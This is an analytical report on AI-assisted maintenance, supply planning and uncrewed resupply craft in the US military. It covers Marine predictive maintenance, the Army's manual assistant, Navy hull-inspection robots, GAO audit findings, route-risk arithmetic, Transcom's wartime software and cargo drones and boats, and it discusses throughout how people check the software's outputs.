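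Lieutenant General William Swan, the deputy commandant for aviation, wants to replace parts before a pilot has to declare an emergency. He explained that Marines now remove a part after it breaks and send it to a workshop, which confirms on a test bench that it is broken. A part removed because it is predicted to fail may still pass that test, so the workshop would also need to measure wear to avoid mistaking a correct prediction for a false alarm.

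Swan set a rough standard for the forecasts: "If it's 90% or so, that's good enough for me." The remark is ambiguous. If he meant that Marines should replace a part once it has a 90% chance of failing, they would wait far too long. By the pump figures, leaving a part with a 50% chance of failing in place costs $50,000 on average, while replacing it costs $10,000. If he meant that nine alerts in ten should be right, Marines would replace few good parts, but the tool might reach that figure by flagging only the most obvious cases and missing the rest.

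The last possibility, that the tool should be correct for 90% of all parts, is much too easy a target. In the invented fleet, a program that never sent an alert would be correct for 980 of 1,000 pumps, or 98%, while the model that nearly halved the bill was correct for only 94.7%. A report on the Yuma trial would be far more useful if it gave separate figures for the share of failures caught and the share of alerts that were false.

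### The Army's AI-Assisted Maintenance pilot

A forecast can identify which machine needs repair, but a soldier still has to know how to fix it. US soldiers have traditionally looked up repair instructions in printed manuals. 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of foreign press reports, puts the manual for one version of the Abrams tank at seven volumes and thousands of pages.

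The Army's Communications-Electronics Command is piloting AI-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), a web application that lets soldiers ask questions about maintenance manuals on phones, tablets and laptops. The command began it nearly two years ago to help the civilian specialists who support repairs in the field, and soldiers tried an early version at the National Training Center in California. In *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, Lawrence (2026) reported in October that the command had digitised between 200 and 250 manuals. The Chinese-language digest gives a goal of about 7,500, so roughly 3% would be done.

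About 4,000 users have given feedback, according to Colonel Cory Armstead, a senior officer in the command's logistics centre. Most asked the command to add more equipment or adjust the repair procedures. The digest describes 4,000 soldiers testing the program in the field at the training centre, but Lawrence's account is probably correct because Lawrence interviewed Armstead directly. The requests for more equipment suggest that users value the program, but they aren't evidence that soldiers now make better repairs.

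For the early versions, developers would take a manual and an AI model and "just jam them together", in Armstead's words, then ask the system questions. This produced "a lot of hallucinations", the same fault that causes language models to cite regulations that do not exist. In a repair, a hallucination might be a plausible but incorrect torque setting for a wheel nut. After several attempts, the command instead had the AI navigate the digitised manuals and pull text directly from them.

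Programs of this kind usually split each manual into short passages and index them. When a soldier asks about a wheel nut, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, then either displays them or passes them to a language model instructed to answer only from them. The soldier can check the answer against the original page. But the search may return the wheel nut passage for the wrong version of the vehicle, or a page that the Army has since revised, and the resulting answer will look as authoritative as a correct one. Armstead described the change as a way to reduce fabricated answers but gave no figure for how many remain.

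Soldiers also use AIAM to report faults. Their supervisors vet these reports and decide what level of repair is appropriate, so a person remains in charge of whether the machine needs work and who should do it. However, supervisors do not necessarily check the instructions that the software later displays. A soldier could follow the wrong procedure on a correctly approved job, so the Army still needs someone to inspect the finished repair.

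When the AI cannot help, soldiers can use the program to send a request to a civilian specialist, who answers by chat or video. Supply clerks can see what is in stock and gather maintenance requests to order parts through the Army's existing logistics system. Nicholaus Saacks, quoted in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026), said the purpose was to take "cognitive and administrative burden" off soldiers.

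Units are short of devices to run AIAM, according to the digest, and the Army is considering an app that would give soldiers secure access from their own phones. The Army will keep training maintainers to use paper manuals, partly because current regulations require it. Paper also works without a network. AIAM does not yet forecast failures, though Armstead called that "the vision". The Army is working with vendors on predictions from sensors and past performance under a separate command-and-control programme.

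### Robots that measure hulls and decks

Corrosion slowly thins a ship's steel plates, but the crew cannot see how thick a plate is, so inspectors measure it with ultrasound. A probe sends a pulse into the metal, and the time the echo takes to return from the far side gives the thickness. The echo takes about 3.4 millionths of a second in a 10-millimetre plate, and about 2.7 millionths if corrosion has thinned the plate to about 8 millimetres. An inspector with a hand-held probe takes one reading at a time, often from scaffolding, while a robot that crawls over the hull can take readings in a dense grid.

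Gecko Robotics, a company in Pittsburgh, makes such robots and the software that turns their readings into maps. In March 2026 Gecko Robotics (2026) announced a five-year contract with the US Navy and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. The contract had a ceiling of $71 million, and other military services can also place orders under it. The first award was worth up to $54 million and began with 18 ships of the Pacific Fleet, including destroyers and amphibious warships. The two agencies have since raised the ceiling to $300 million, according to a company release carried in Seapower's *Gecko Robotics’ Contract More than Quadruples to $300 Million* (2026). The ceiling is the most that the government may order under the contract, and it may order less.

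One reason for the increase is a robot called Komodo, which inspects decks without removing their thick non-skid coating. It rolls across the deck, sending ultrasound through the coating into the metal below and mapping the readings. Gecko's president told Seapower that it can do this at sea, six to 12 months before the ship is due for maintenance. Repair yards previously had to strip the coating to see the damage, so they found it only after the ship had arrived.

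Gecko claims that its technology can save up to $8 million in repairs per ship and find structural problems up to 50 times faster than traditional methods. It also says one robotic flight-deck survey avoided more than three months of possible delay. The company attributes some of its results to Navy data, but these are a supplier's figures for its own product, and "up to" describes the best case. The measurements themselves have better support. IoT World Today's *Ship-Scaling Robot Helps Navy Identify Structural Damage* reported that the Navy formally approved Gecko's ultrasonic gridding method before expanding the work to an amphibious assault ship and a destroyer. A trial in Yokosuka, Japan, used a wall-climbing robot on the destroyer USS Howard and a dry dock gate. NCMS's *ROV Brings New Success to Naval Asset Inspections* reported that the method could significantly cut working hours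 and safety risk there, though NCMS, a manufacturing research consortium, took part in the collaboration.

Even an inspection that is 50 times faster may not shorten a repair by much. South (2025) reported in *Navy's readiness push means longer maintenance for current ships* that Navy ships spend up to a year in dry dock on average. If inspection takes 60 days of a 365-day stay and a robot cuts it to just over one day, the ship still stays for about 306 days. Scanning early may help more, because a yard that knows months before the repair which plates are thin can have the steel and welders ready.

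People at the yard and in the Navy still decide what to repair. *Robotics and Ship Repairs* (Stancy, 2026) reports that Gecko's software models the ship from the readings, and that shipyard workers use it to pinpoint areas that may need work. On decks, the Navy uses Komodo's measurements to determine which areas need attention. Workers can catch false alarms fairly well, since they will notice if they cut into sound steel. Missed damage is harder to catch, because if workers look only where the map shows a problem, nobody will examine a thin plate that it shows as healthy. A careful yard would therefore also re-measure by hand a sample of the areas it shows as healthy.

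A single scan shows only the current condition, so engineers need repeated scans to make predictions. If a plate thins from 10 millimetres to 9 in two years and must not fall below 8, they can plan to replace it within another two years, assuming that corrosion continues at the same rate.

Defense One's *US Navy to use wall-climbing robots to inspect ships* (2026) reports that only 41% of the Navy's ships finished maintenance on time in 2025, against a goal of 71%, and that 52 of its roughly 290 ships were under repair in January 2026. The admiral in charge was aiming for more than 60% on time in 2026. Any improvement would be hard to attribute to the inspection robots, because the Navy is also changing how it plans work and orders materials.

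### The accountability office's findings

The Pentagon issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, and in 2007 it told each service to put a single office in charge of it, fund it and start implementing it wherever it was feasible and worthwhile. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found limited progress. The services had pilot projects on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The department was then spending about $90 billion a year to maintain its weapon systems, and it did most of that maintenance on a fixed schedule or after something broke.

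Army and Navy officials gave the auditors examples in which predictive maintenance had possibly prevented accidents, on the AH-64 Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (Cohen, 2022) reports that officials also estimated savings of hundreds of millions of dollars. The auditors did not conclude that the method fails, but the services acknowledged that their examples came from limited experience, and they generally had no measures for judging results. The possibly prevented accidents are a good reason to run a proper comparison, but they are weak evidence without one.

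Some obstacles had little to do with software. Supply rules often assumed that a unit would order a part after the old one broke, so a maintainer with a correct forecast might have been unable to get the replacement. The services had begun to let units order ahead of need. Maintainers also had to accept removing parts that still worked, a cultural change that GAO said would need sustained attention from leaders. Enthusiasm also varied. The Air Force chose the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker partly because officers or programme offices responsible for them had argued for predictive maintenance, according to Army Technology's account of the report. This is a reasonable way to start, but it tends to select the most willing units, whose results may not carry over to the rest.

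GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each service. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine, and seven were still open.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one office in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write a full implementation plan | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set measurable goals | Open | Open | Done | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

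This is better than the record for GAO's military readiness recommendations overall. In a 2026 statement, GAO counted nearly 200 since 2022, of which more than 150 needed further action. Under the 16 recommendations, every service has now named an office to lead the work and three have written plans, but only the Navy has finished the parts that would show whether predictive maintenance is working.

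The Army has said it will develop its measures through experiments, possibly in 2027. The Air Force expected to set its own by December 2025 and a reporting procedure by June 2026, but had sent GAO no update by January 2026. The Marine Corps has an office in charge, which it shares with the Navy, but has completed nothing else. The Department of the Navy replied on its behalf that not every weapon system is suitable and that it needed further study. This is fair, because a model can do badly on parts that seldom fail. The Department also expected to finish a set of pilot studies on measurement by the end of fiscal year 2024, but GAO had heard nothing more by January 2026. The Corps' aviation branch was preparing to hand its forecasting tool to the unit at Yuma, although GAO had not confirmed that there was a finished plan for measuring the results.

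The Navy's measures illustrate what such a plan involves. It tracks the average time between failures and the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour, and since April 2025 its guidance has called for annual reports. Counting both kinds of hours matters because a model that flags far too many parts would reduce breakdowns and unscheduled hours, and the wasted work would appear only in the scheduled hours.

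## Planning supply and transport

Supply planners can also use a forecast that a ship's pump will fail next month to anticipate the need for a new one. They must likewise estimate how much fuel and food and how many batteries each unit will use, decide how much of each to keep nearby, and choose the routes and vehicles for resupply.

### From forecast to delivery

Suppose that Marines on an island use 10 radio batteries a day on average, and that a supply boat arrives 12 days after they order. They will use about 120 batteries while they wait, plus or minus some variation, so they need to reorder while they still have 120 and a buffer. A common formula is:

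reorder level = *d* × *L* + *z* × *s* × √*L*

Here *d* is average daily use, *L* is the wait in days, *s* is the standard deviation of daily use (roughly, how far a typical day differs from the average) and *z* depends on how sure the planner wants to be that the batteries will last until the boat comes. For a 95% chance, *z* is about 1.645. If *s* is 5, the buffer is then 28 batteries and the reorder level is 148.

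Machine learning can estimate *d*, *s* and *L*. For example, a model might predict battery use from the number of patrols planned and the temperature. But a person has to choose the 95% figure, because it determines how often the Marines may run out. Raising it to 99% takes only 12 more batteries, which is inexpensive, but a similar change for helicopter engines might not be.

The choice of vehicle also affects the stock level. An aircraft that arrives in three days cuts the reorder level from 148 batteries to about 44. If the enemy then closes the airfield, those 44 last little more than four days, and the boat still takes 12 days. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, described a similar dependence at a much larger scale in *Statement of General Randall Reed* (2026), given to the Senate in March. When there are too few ships, aircraft have to take the extra load, and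 Reed asked for more shallow-draft vessels in the Pacific to relieve them.

Planners usually model the map as a network when choosing routes. *Contested Logistics* (Smith, 2024) describes the network's points as depots, transit stops and units, and gives each link a weight, which may be distance, money or risk. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, finds the path with the lowest total weight by repeatedly extending the lowest-weight partial path found so far until it reaches the destination. Risk needs an adjustment because the algorithm adds weights, while chances of survival multiply. A convoy with a 0.95 chance of completing each of two legs has about a 0.9 chance of completing both, provided the dangers on the two legs are unrelated. Software can use the negative logarithm of each chance as the weight, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances.

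Supply planners work within limits such as depot stocks, units' minimum needs, the size of cargo holds, crew rest and overflight bans. They may aim to deliver the most pallets or to spend the least. Smith, who teaches operations research at the US Army's logistics university, warns against copying commercial firms, which mostly plan for profit. Smith wants the Army to optimise for resilience to disruption instead, while keeping risk within a stated limit.

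Forecasts can also replace requests. Reed told the Senate that the command was moving from a "pull" system, in which units ask for supplies, to a predictive "push" system that delivers them before anyone asks. In *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, Solis (2026) argues for this change on the military grounds that a request exposes a unit's communications and can reveal its intentions. But a request also comes from someone who has checked the unit's stock. Without requests, planners lose that check on the forecast and need another way to find out when a unit is getting the wrong supplies.

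### Two routes and a break-even chance

Suppose planning software is comparing two routes to supply an island. Route A carries 100 pallets with a 0.9 chance of arrival, and route B carries 80 with a 0.95 chance. Each load arrives whole or not at all. On average A delivers 90 pallets and B delivers 76, so the software recommends A.

But the threat data for route A may be old. If the enemy has moved missiles within range since the last report, A's true chance of delivery might be 0.6. It would then deliver 60 pallets on average, 16 fewer than B.

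The two routes are equally good when A's chance of arrival is 76/100, or 0.76. An officer who sees only that A ranks above B can do little except trust or reject the ranking. Given the 0.76 figure, the officer only has to judge whether A's chance is still better than about three in four, and a nine-day-old threat report and a boat missing since Tuesday might be enough to judge that.

The break-even figure also depends on route B, because A is better when its chance of arrival is more than 0.8 times B's. If the same missiles cut B's chance to 0.5, the break-even falls to 0.4, and A is better even if its own chance is only 0.6. A useful display would therefore recalculate the figure when the officer changes either estimate.

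Maximizing the average delivery may also be the wrong goal. If the Marines need 80 pallets to hold out until the next delivery, route B gives them a 95% chance of getting enough and route A only 90%, even on the software's original figures. The 20 extra pallets on route A are of little use to a unit that might receive nothing. Before the software starts ranking routes, a commander has to decide whether to aim for the largest average or the safest minimum.

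Smith emphasises another weakness of the best route, which is that an enemy with the same information can work it out too. Smith's remedy comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. Planners assign each route a probability and use those probabilities to choose one at random for each delivery. Suppose the enemy can ambush only one of the two routes, an ambush always succeeds, and there is no other danger. If the planners always use A, the enemy will learn to wait there and nothing will get through. If they use A four times in nine and B five times in nine, they deliver about 44 pallets on average wherever the enemy waits. They use B more often, even though it carries the smaller load, because the enemy has more to gain by watching A.

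Smith cautions that such calculations assume a rational opponent, and real opponents may behave differently. Random choice also complicates human review. An officer who keeps overruling the draw in favour of the route that looks best will restore the pattern the enemy is looking for, so it is more useful to review the set of probabilities. Daws (2026), in *U.S. TRANSCOM deploys randomised AI to secure military logistics*, reports that Transportation Command has adopted randomised planning to guard against disruption.

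### The Marine Corps' decision engine in the Pacific

A Marine planner who wants to know whether a deployed unit has what it needs must query several databases, compare supply levels with maintenance records and build a spreadsheet. That can take days. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (August 2026) reported that Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, was testing Manifest, software that might do it in hours or less. Its maker, Tagup, calls it a "logistics decision engine".

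Manifest's supply data cover more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, with their locations and delivery times. Its demand data come from inventories, service requests and maintenance records. Jon Garrity, Tagup's chief executive, said that headquarters had generally not used such detailed records to plan for a whole theatre. Marines can ask the system questions in plain language through an interface called Argus.

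Manifest generates alternative plans for what to put where and when, and estimates how each would affect readiness, cost and operational risk. For example, it might compare keeping spare generators at one central depot with spreading them across six islands. Using a central depot requires fewer generators, but spreading them out gets them to the islands sooner and reduces the number a single missile could destroy.

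The command described Manifest as a "decision-support tool", so Marines still choose among the options. Manifest therefore has less authority than the software in the Marine Corps vignette, which adjusts supply routes and leaves Marines to affirm or reject its output. How much control Marines have in practice will depend on whether planners can see the assumptions behind each option. For example, a planner can't make much use of a risk score for the six islands without knowing how often the software expects a boat to get through.

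The Pacific test has no published results yet. The savings reported with the announcement come from the Corps' medical logistics, where Tagup says Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25% and materiel handled by 30% without reducing readiness. In September 2025, Tagup's *U.S. Marine Corps Medical Logistics Unit Renews Contract* had put those figures at 20% and 40%. The two announcements may cover different periods, but Tagup did not explain the difference in either. In the earlier one, the company also claimed a 13% gain in readiness for the same budget, based on simulations.

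Even if the savings are real, they may not show that supply would hold up in a Pacific war. A medical store can save money by holding less stock that would expire, and nobody may notice the smaller reserve in peacetime. Smith warns against "razor-thin margins" in a supply line under enemy attack. A better test would measure how often the store could not supply what a unit requested, both in normal use and in an exercise with wartime consumption.

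The Corps is also paying for other planning tools. In June 2026 DEFCON AI announced a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement for Marine Corps logistics. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has awarded two other companies contracts for a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*. Because these products are meant for similar work, the services could test them by having each one plan the same past operation and comparing the results with what units consumed.

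### Transportation Command's wartime applications

Transportation Command moves troops and cargo worldwide and evacuates patients. When the war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of the operations centre, where they built software to solve problems that staff brought them. According to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, they produced roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

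Samuelson wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, followed by rounds of feedback and improvement. The engineers could work that fast partly because they built on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that already combined the command's data and supported secure development.

One tool was for the command's political adviser, who was receiving many State Department cables. It searched hundreds of pages and summarised the cables likely to affect transport, such as those about access to bases or restrictions on overflight. Another tool reviewed the previous day's aircraft movements and cargo. When Reed asked each morning what had happened, it produced a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Four or five people had previously spent hours on that work.

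Both tools reported information and left the decisions to people, but an error could still affect a decision. If the cable tool missed a country's withdrawal of overflight permission, planners might send an aircraft on a route it could not legally fly. If 20 cables a day mattered and the tool found 95% of them, it would miss one a day on average, and the adviser could not tell which.

The main check Samuelson described was feedback from the people using the tools. They would quickly notice a slow program or a summary that contradicted the screens around them. They would be much less likely to notice a missing cable, so somebody would need to read a random sample of the rejected cables. The daily summary is easier to check because staff can compare its count of late movements with the underlying records.

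Some of the prototypes were still in use in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that staff find them helpful. But a prototype built in a day for an emergency needs a proper test before it becomes routine, and staff who arrive later may not know about the shortcuts its builders took.

The wartime applications were part of a wider change in how the command planned. Reed told reporters in April that "smart" systems had helped the command develop options and make decisions faster. The command had rerouted aircraft through other ports and airfields and stored fuel in more places, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). The software can't be credited with all of this, because Reed said the command never plans around "a single point of success" and deals with disruption at sea every day.

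### When war does not resemble the records

War can make a good forecast useless within days. If fighting doubles the Marines' battery use to 20 a day, the 148 batteries that should have covered a 12-day wait last just over seven days. By then, a forecast that averages the past 30 days would have risen only to about 12 a day. The buffer is also too small if heavy days come in runs, as they tend to in a battle, because the formula assumes that each day's use is independent. In the extreme case, where use is high or low on all 12 days together, a 95% chance of lasting the wait requires a buffer of about 99 batteries instead of 28.

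More peacetime data would not fix this. Smith points out that armies have few records of supplying forces under attack in comparable conditions. Developers can simulate such records, but a model trained on them may amplify any bias in the simulation. If the simulation's designers assume that ports reopen after two days, the model will rate a three-day reserve as enough.

The Iran war disrupted U.S. Navy supply in a way that would have been hard to predict from past records. In *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026), a Military Sealift Command official explained that the Navy lost access to fuel infrastructure in the Middle East and had to rethink how it supplied ships at sea. A model trained on earlier years might have estimated the ships' fuel use correctly but still planned to collect the fuel from a place they could no longer reach.

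According to a student paper summarised in Air University's *Epic Fury*, the war also produced real evidence on failure rates, transport times and bottlenecks under the stress of combat. Planners should use that evidence, but carefully, because a war in the western Pacific would involve longer distances and a stronger enemy. A model that fits the Iran data closely might make wrong predictions with high confidence there.

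Planners can prepare for some surprises by testing a plan against many possible futures. A civilian logistics project at MIT drew random values for uncertain inputs, solved the transport problem again for each set and looked for weaknesses in the results. A military planner could do the same with 1,000 combinations of fuel use, port closures and losses. If the plan fails in 150 of them, and the same port is closed in 120 of those, the plan's dependence on that port is a weakness worth fixing. The trials cover only the events people include, so they would miss this weakness if nobody thought to include that port's closure.

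### When the enemy reaches the data

Bad weather may interrupt supplies, but opponents can also look for weak points in the plan and target them. A March 2026 hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) records a warning that China and Russia were "intentionally targeting" the American logistics network. Reed told DefenseScoop that he expects opponents to contest the command's information as well as its movements by air, land and sea.

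The simplest attack is to cut the connection between a depot and the planning system. Suppose a depot that uses five pallets of water a day reports 40 pallets and then loses its link. After six days it has 10 left, but the planning screen may still show 40. Software can reduce the danger by displaying the age of each figure and by subtracting expected use, which would bring the estimate close to 10. But the estimate becomes less reliable every day, especially if the attack that cut the link also changed how much water the depot needs.

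False data is harder to catch. In the route example, an attacker who wants the convoy to take route A only has to raise that route's recorded chance of arrival from 0.6 to above 0.76. A label showing the age of the data would not help, because the false entry could carry that morning's date. Planners need a second source that the attacker has not reached, such as a recent report from a crew that travelled the route or, for a depot, a stock count by hand.

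Combining data on one platform can make errors harder to spot. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, and its uses now include supply chains, readiness and budgets. A shared platform spares planners from reconciling different spreadsheets, but differences between spreadsheets sometimes reveal an error. Planners who compare two screens that draw on the same false record will see no discrepancy.

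To protect transport from attack, Reed wants ships and aircraft to receive threat data and change course on the way, using links that resist jamming and cyberattack. This reliance on communication conflicts somewhat with the argument for push supply. A unit that avoids sending requests because the enemy might detect its radio also has reason to avoid sending constant stock updates. Software can forecast the unit's needs while it is silent, but planners then have less evidence that the forecast is right.

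As a safeguard, Smith wants soldiers to keep training with traditional planning factors, which are standard rates such as litres of water per person per day. An officer can use them to estimate by hand, without a network, that 200 people at 15 litres each need 3,000 litres a day. The estimate is crude, but planners can use it to keep supplies moving when the system is down and to catch an absurd forecast, such as 300 litres, when it is running.

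### The US Navy's integration problem

Good forecasts are of limited use if the officers who plan operations ignore them. In *Integration and Innovation Challenges in U.S. Navy Logistics*, Lewis and Dew (2025), who teach at the Naval Postgraduate School, argue that the US Navy's larger problem is management and leadership. They write that the Navy treats logistics as secondary and divides responsibility for it. The Secretary's office oversees shipbuilding, while the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations oversees most ship repair. GAO found that the two offices had worked at cross purposes, even though many of the same companies both build and repair ships.

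Lewis and Dew also point to officers' logistics knowledge and purchasing authority. Navy leaders regard weak logistics knowledge among officers of the main combat branches as a "critical force vulnerability". After the Fat Leonard affair, a bribery scandal over contracts to service ships in foreign ports, the Navy sharply restricted what deployed supply officers could buy. The Marine Corps, by contrast, has been expanding the role of its deployed contracting officers. Software might find a local supplier for either service in seconds, but the Navy officer might lack the authority to sign the contract.

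Lewis and Dew also want better tools. They complain about outdated software and want satellite internet across the surface fleet. They acknowledge that the Secretary's office is trying to coordinate shipbuilding and repair more closely. Reed gave a more favourable picture of logistics across the services, saying that almost every combatant command and service had helped during the Iran war. That is some evidence that they can cooperate in a crisis, but little evidence of how the Navy sets its budgets or trains its officers in ordinary years.

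Transportation Command's experience supports Lewis and Dew in one respect. Its engineers could have written the same programs in their old building, but working beside the people responsible let them see problems develop instead of learning of them by email. The student paper on the Iran war similarly proposes that the Air Force build supply data and logistics command into its air operations centres.

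Some shortages cannot be fixed by software or a new seating plan. When Lewis and Dew wrote, the Navy planned to sideline 17 support ships because it lacked the civilian mariners to crew them. Route-planning software could still show an admiral which deliveries would fail without those crews.

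## Uncrewed vehicles for resupply

The services justify uncrewed cargo craft more often by the danger of resupply work than by the shortage of mariners, which the craft would also ease. A drone or small boat can take ammunition to a unit within range of enemy missiles without endangering a pilot or crew. People still have to load, launch, watch, unload and repair it.

Three programmes are well documented in public sources. The US Marine Corps flies the TRV-150C, a cargo drone about two metres wide, and is experimenting with the Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel (ALPV), a 55-foot boat that sits very low in the water. The Royal Navy flies the Malloy T-150, a drone that carries parts between ships.

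### One delivery from loading to handover

Suppose a Marine platoon 8 kilometres from its supply point needs 30 radio batteries, and the supply point has a TRV-150C. The drone can carry up to 120 pounds over a combat radius of 9 kilometres, according to NAVAIR's *Unmanned Logistics Systems*. (NAVAIR is the US Naval Air Systems Command.)

People decide what to load. If each battery weighs 3 pounds, a load of 30 weighs 90 pounds plus packing. A Marine weighs the load, fixes it to the drone and checks the drone's own charge. A heavier load shortens the flight. The Malloy T-150B, for example, can fly 13 to 37.5 kilometres depending on what it lifts (Royal Navy, 2026).

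The operator then plans the route as a series of waypoints. The U.S. Marine Corps described a 2023 demonstration in which the drone was programmed to fly a short distance, drop its load at a specified spot and return. Someone also has to confirm that no helicopter or artillery shell will cross the route during the flight, because the drone cannot detect this itself. Anyone in charge can cancel the delivery before launch.

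Once the drone is airborne, its software adjusts the motors to hold its course against the wind. At its cruising speed of 50 knots, the trip takes just over five minutes. The Marine Corps requires the drone to accept commands in flight, according to *Developing a Concept of Employment for Marine Corps ULS-A*, a thesis by a Marine logistics officer (Beger, 2024). An operator can therefore intervene as long as the radio link holds.

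A drone that follows waypoints avoids only the obstacles its planner knew about. If engineers put up a radio mast yesterday and the map is a week old, the drone may hit the mast. A vehicle with suitable sensors could detect the mast and steer around it, but its operator would learn of the detour only as it happened. Boats have a greater need to detect and avoid obstacles because they share harbours with ferries and fishing boats. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military seeks more ALPV capability to resupply troops* (2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit wanted a new cargo vessel that could move autonomously through congested waterways and ports.

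Hills, jamming or a broken radio can cut the link between a resupply drone and its operator at any point. While the link is down, nobody can stop the drone, and it does what people chose beforehand. It might carry on, circle until the link returns, fly home or land at once. Carrying on delivers the cargo, unless the platoon expecting it has moved. Flying home saves the drone but may lead a watching enemy to the supply point, and landing at once leaves the cargo for whoever finds it. The choice therefore belongs in the plan for each flight. The Royal Australian Navy quotes a 2016 Pentagon study, which says that when communications are lost "the system must reliably behave in known ways".

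A boat may be out of contact for much longer. At an assumed 10 knots, a voyage of 2,000 nautical miles takes more than eight days. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its vessel to work when communications are down and wants people to be able to take over. During an outage, however, people can take over only if someone is close enough to steer the boat directly. Planners would need to decide how long the boat may go unsupervised and what it should do if nobody answers when that time is up.

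The TRV-150C can land or release its load automatically. Marines at the landing site still have to keep it clear, and they need a way to call off the landing if someone walks underneath. Landing on a ship is harder because the deck moves. In 2025 a Malloy T-150 flew just over a mile from the aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales to the destroyer HMS Dauntless. The drone took off and crossed autonomously, then the crew of Dauntless took control and guided it onto the flight deck (Royal Navy, 2025). A handover like this is safe only if both crews always know who is in control.

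Finally, the platoon unhooks the load, counts the batteries and reports back. The drone can record where and when it released its cargo, but not whether the right people picked it up. If the stock system counts a release as a delivery, it will show that the platoon has 30 batteries it may never have received.

### The Australian forecast and what followed

In 2020 the Royal Australian Navy sorted possible missions for uncrewed craft into those possible with existing technology, those that needed technology expected soon, and those that needed significant development in the years to 2040. It expected small cargo flights in permissive settings, where nobody is trying to shoot the aircraft down, to be possible sooner than cargo flights in hostile ones.

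From December 2011 to April 2014, the US Marines used an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter to carry cargo in Afghanistan, where roadside bombs threatened their convoys. It moved more than 2,250 tons, an average of between two and three tons a day, and spared drivers the danger of the roads. But American forces controlled the air, as Beger points out, so the helicopter itself faced little danger.

The Royal Australian Navy listed no cargo missions for uncrewed boats, and its later investment went mainly to other work. In the foreword to its *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025*, Rear Admiral Peter Quinn named major new projects for mine countermeasures, undersea surveillance and uncrewed aircraft, but none specifically for cargo.

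The American and British programmes have gone further. The figures below come from NAVAIR and the Royal Navy, except those for the boat, which come from its maker, Leidos, as quoted by DefenseScoop.

| | TRV-150C drone | Low-profile vessel | Malloy T-150 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 120 lb (54 kg) | 5 tons | Up to 68 kg |
| Distance | 9 km radius | 2,000 nautical miles | 13 to 37.5 km, depending on load |
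| Human control | Two Marines, with automated flight and landing | Marines plan from a distance or steer within line of sight | Two operators; the receiving ship can guide the landing |
| Status in 2026 | Fielded to logistics units; early trials at sea | Experimental, with a larger version under contract | Operational with the carrier strike group |

The published figures for the Marines' resupply drone have shrunk. In 2023 the Marine Corps gave it a payload of 150 pounds and a range of 9 miles, or about 14 kilometres. NAVAIR gives its radius as 9 kilometres in one place and 12 in another, and someone may have confused miles with kilometres. With a radius of 12 kilometres, the drone could reach a unit 11 kilometres away and return, but with a radius of 9 it could not.

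The Marine Corps has declared initial operational capability for the TRV-150C cargo drone, meaning that a first unit can use it. Operators in Hawaii completed 36 training flights before the declaration, according to Naval Aviation News (2024). The plan in May 2024 was to give every logistics battalion three to six drones by 2028, according to Defense One's *Marine logistics battalions to get resupply drones by 2028* (2024). Defence Blog's *US Marine Corps buys more TRV-150C cargo drones* reports a later order of 31 more for $9.8 million, which is a little over $300,000 each.

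The use of cargo drones from ships is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Navy's *Marines conduct cargo UAS shipboard testing* (2026) describes a two-week trial aboard an amphibious transport ship, with multiple launches and recoveries. The Navy called it a "proof-of-concept evaluation" and said that its staff still had to refine the procedures and develop training.

Marines began training with the low-profile vessel at Okinawa in January 2025. Bobrowski (2025) reports in *12th LLB Marines Train with ALPV, Enhance Autonomous Logistics Capabilities* that ten of them learned to control it through a mission planner that works from anywhere in the world, and to steer it directly when it was in sight. That September they sent it on a three-day passage to the waters around Amami Oshima, with a stop planned at another island to unload. Naval News' *U.S. Marine Corps’ ALPV USV Sets Off on First Island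 Chain Transit* (2025) reports that they had cancelled a further leg to islands less than 100 miles from Taiwan. Photographs published by the 31st MEU (2025) show another unit practising collecting supplies from a vessel at sea in December.

The fleet is tiny, with three vessels known to Naval News in September 2025. Defense Daily's *DIU Seeks Larger Capacity Autonomous Low Profile Sea Vehicles For Shore Resupply* cites an official who said in May 2025 that two were being tested at Okinawa and two more were coming.

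In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for a vessel that could carry at least 18,000 pounds, nearly twice the load of the Leidos boat, over the same distance. In November it gave Saronic, an American boat maker, an agreement to deliver a prototype. In a company release carried by Seapower Magazine, *Saronic Awarded DIU Contract to Deliver Autonomous Low Profile Vessel* (2026), Saronic says its software has operated for more than 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours. Those miles came from the company's other vessels, so they are decent evidence that the software can navigate but don't show how a new hull will handle a heavy load or a beach. The total would also be stronger evidence if Saronic had published how often a person had to step in.

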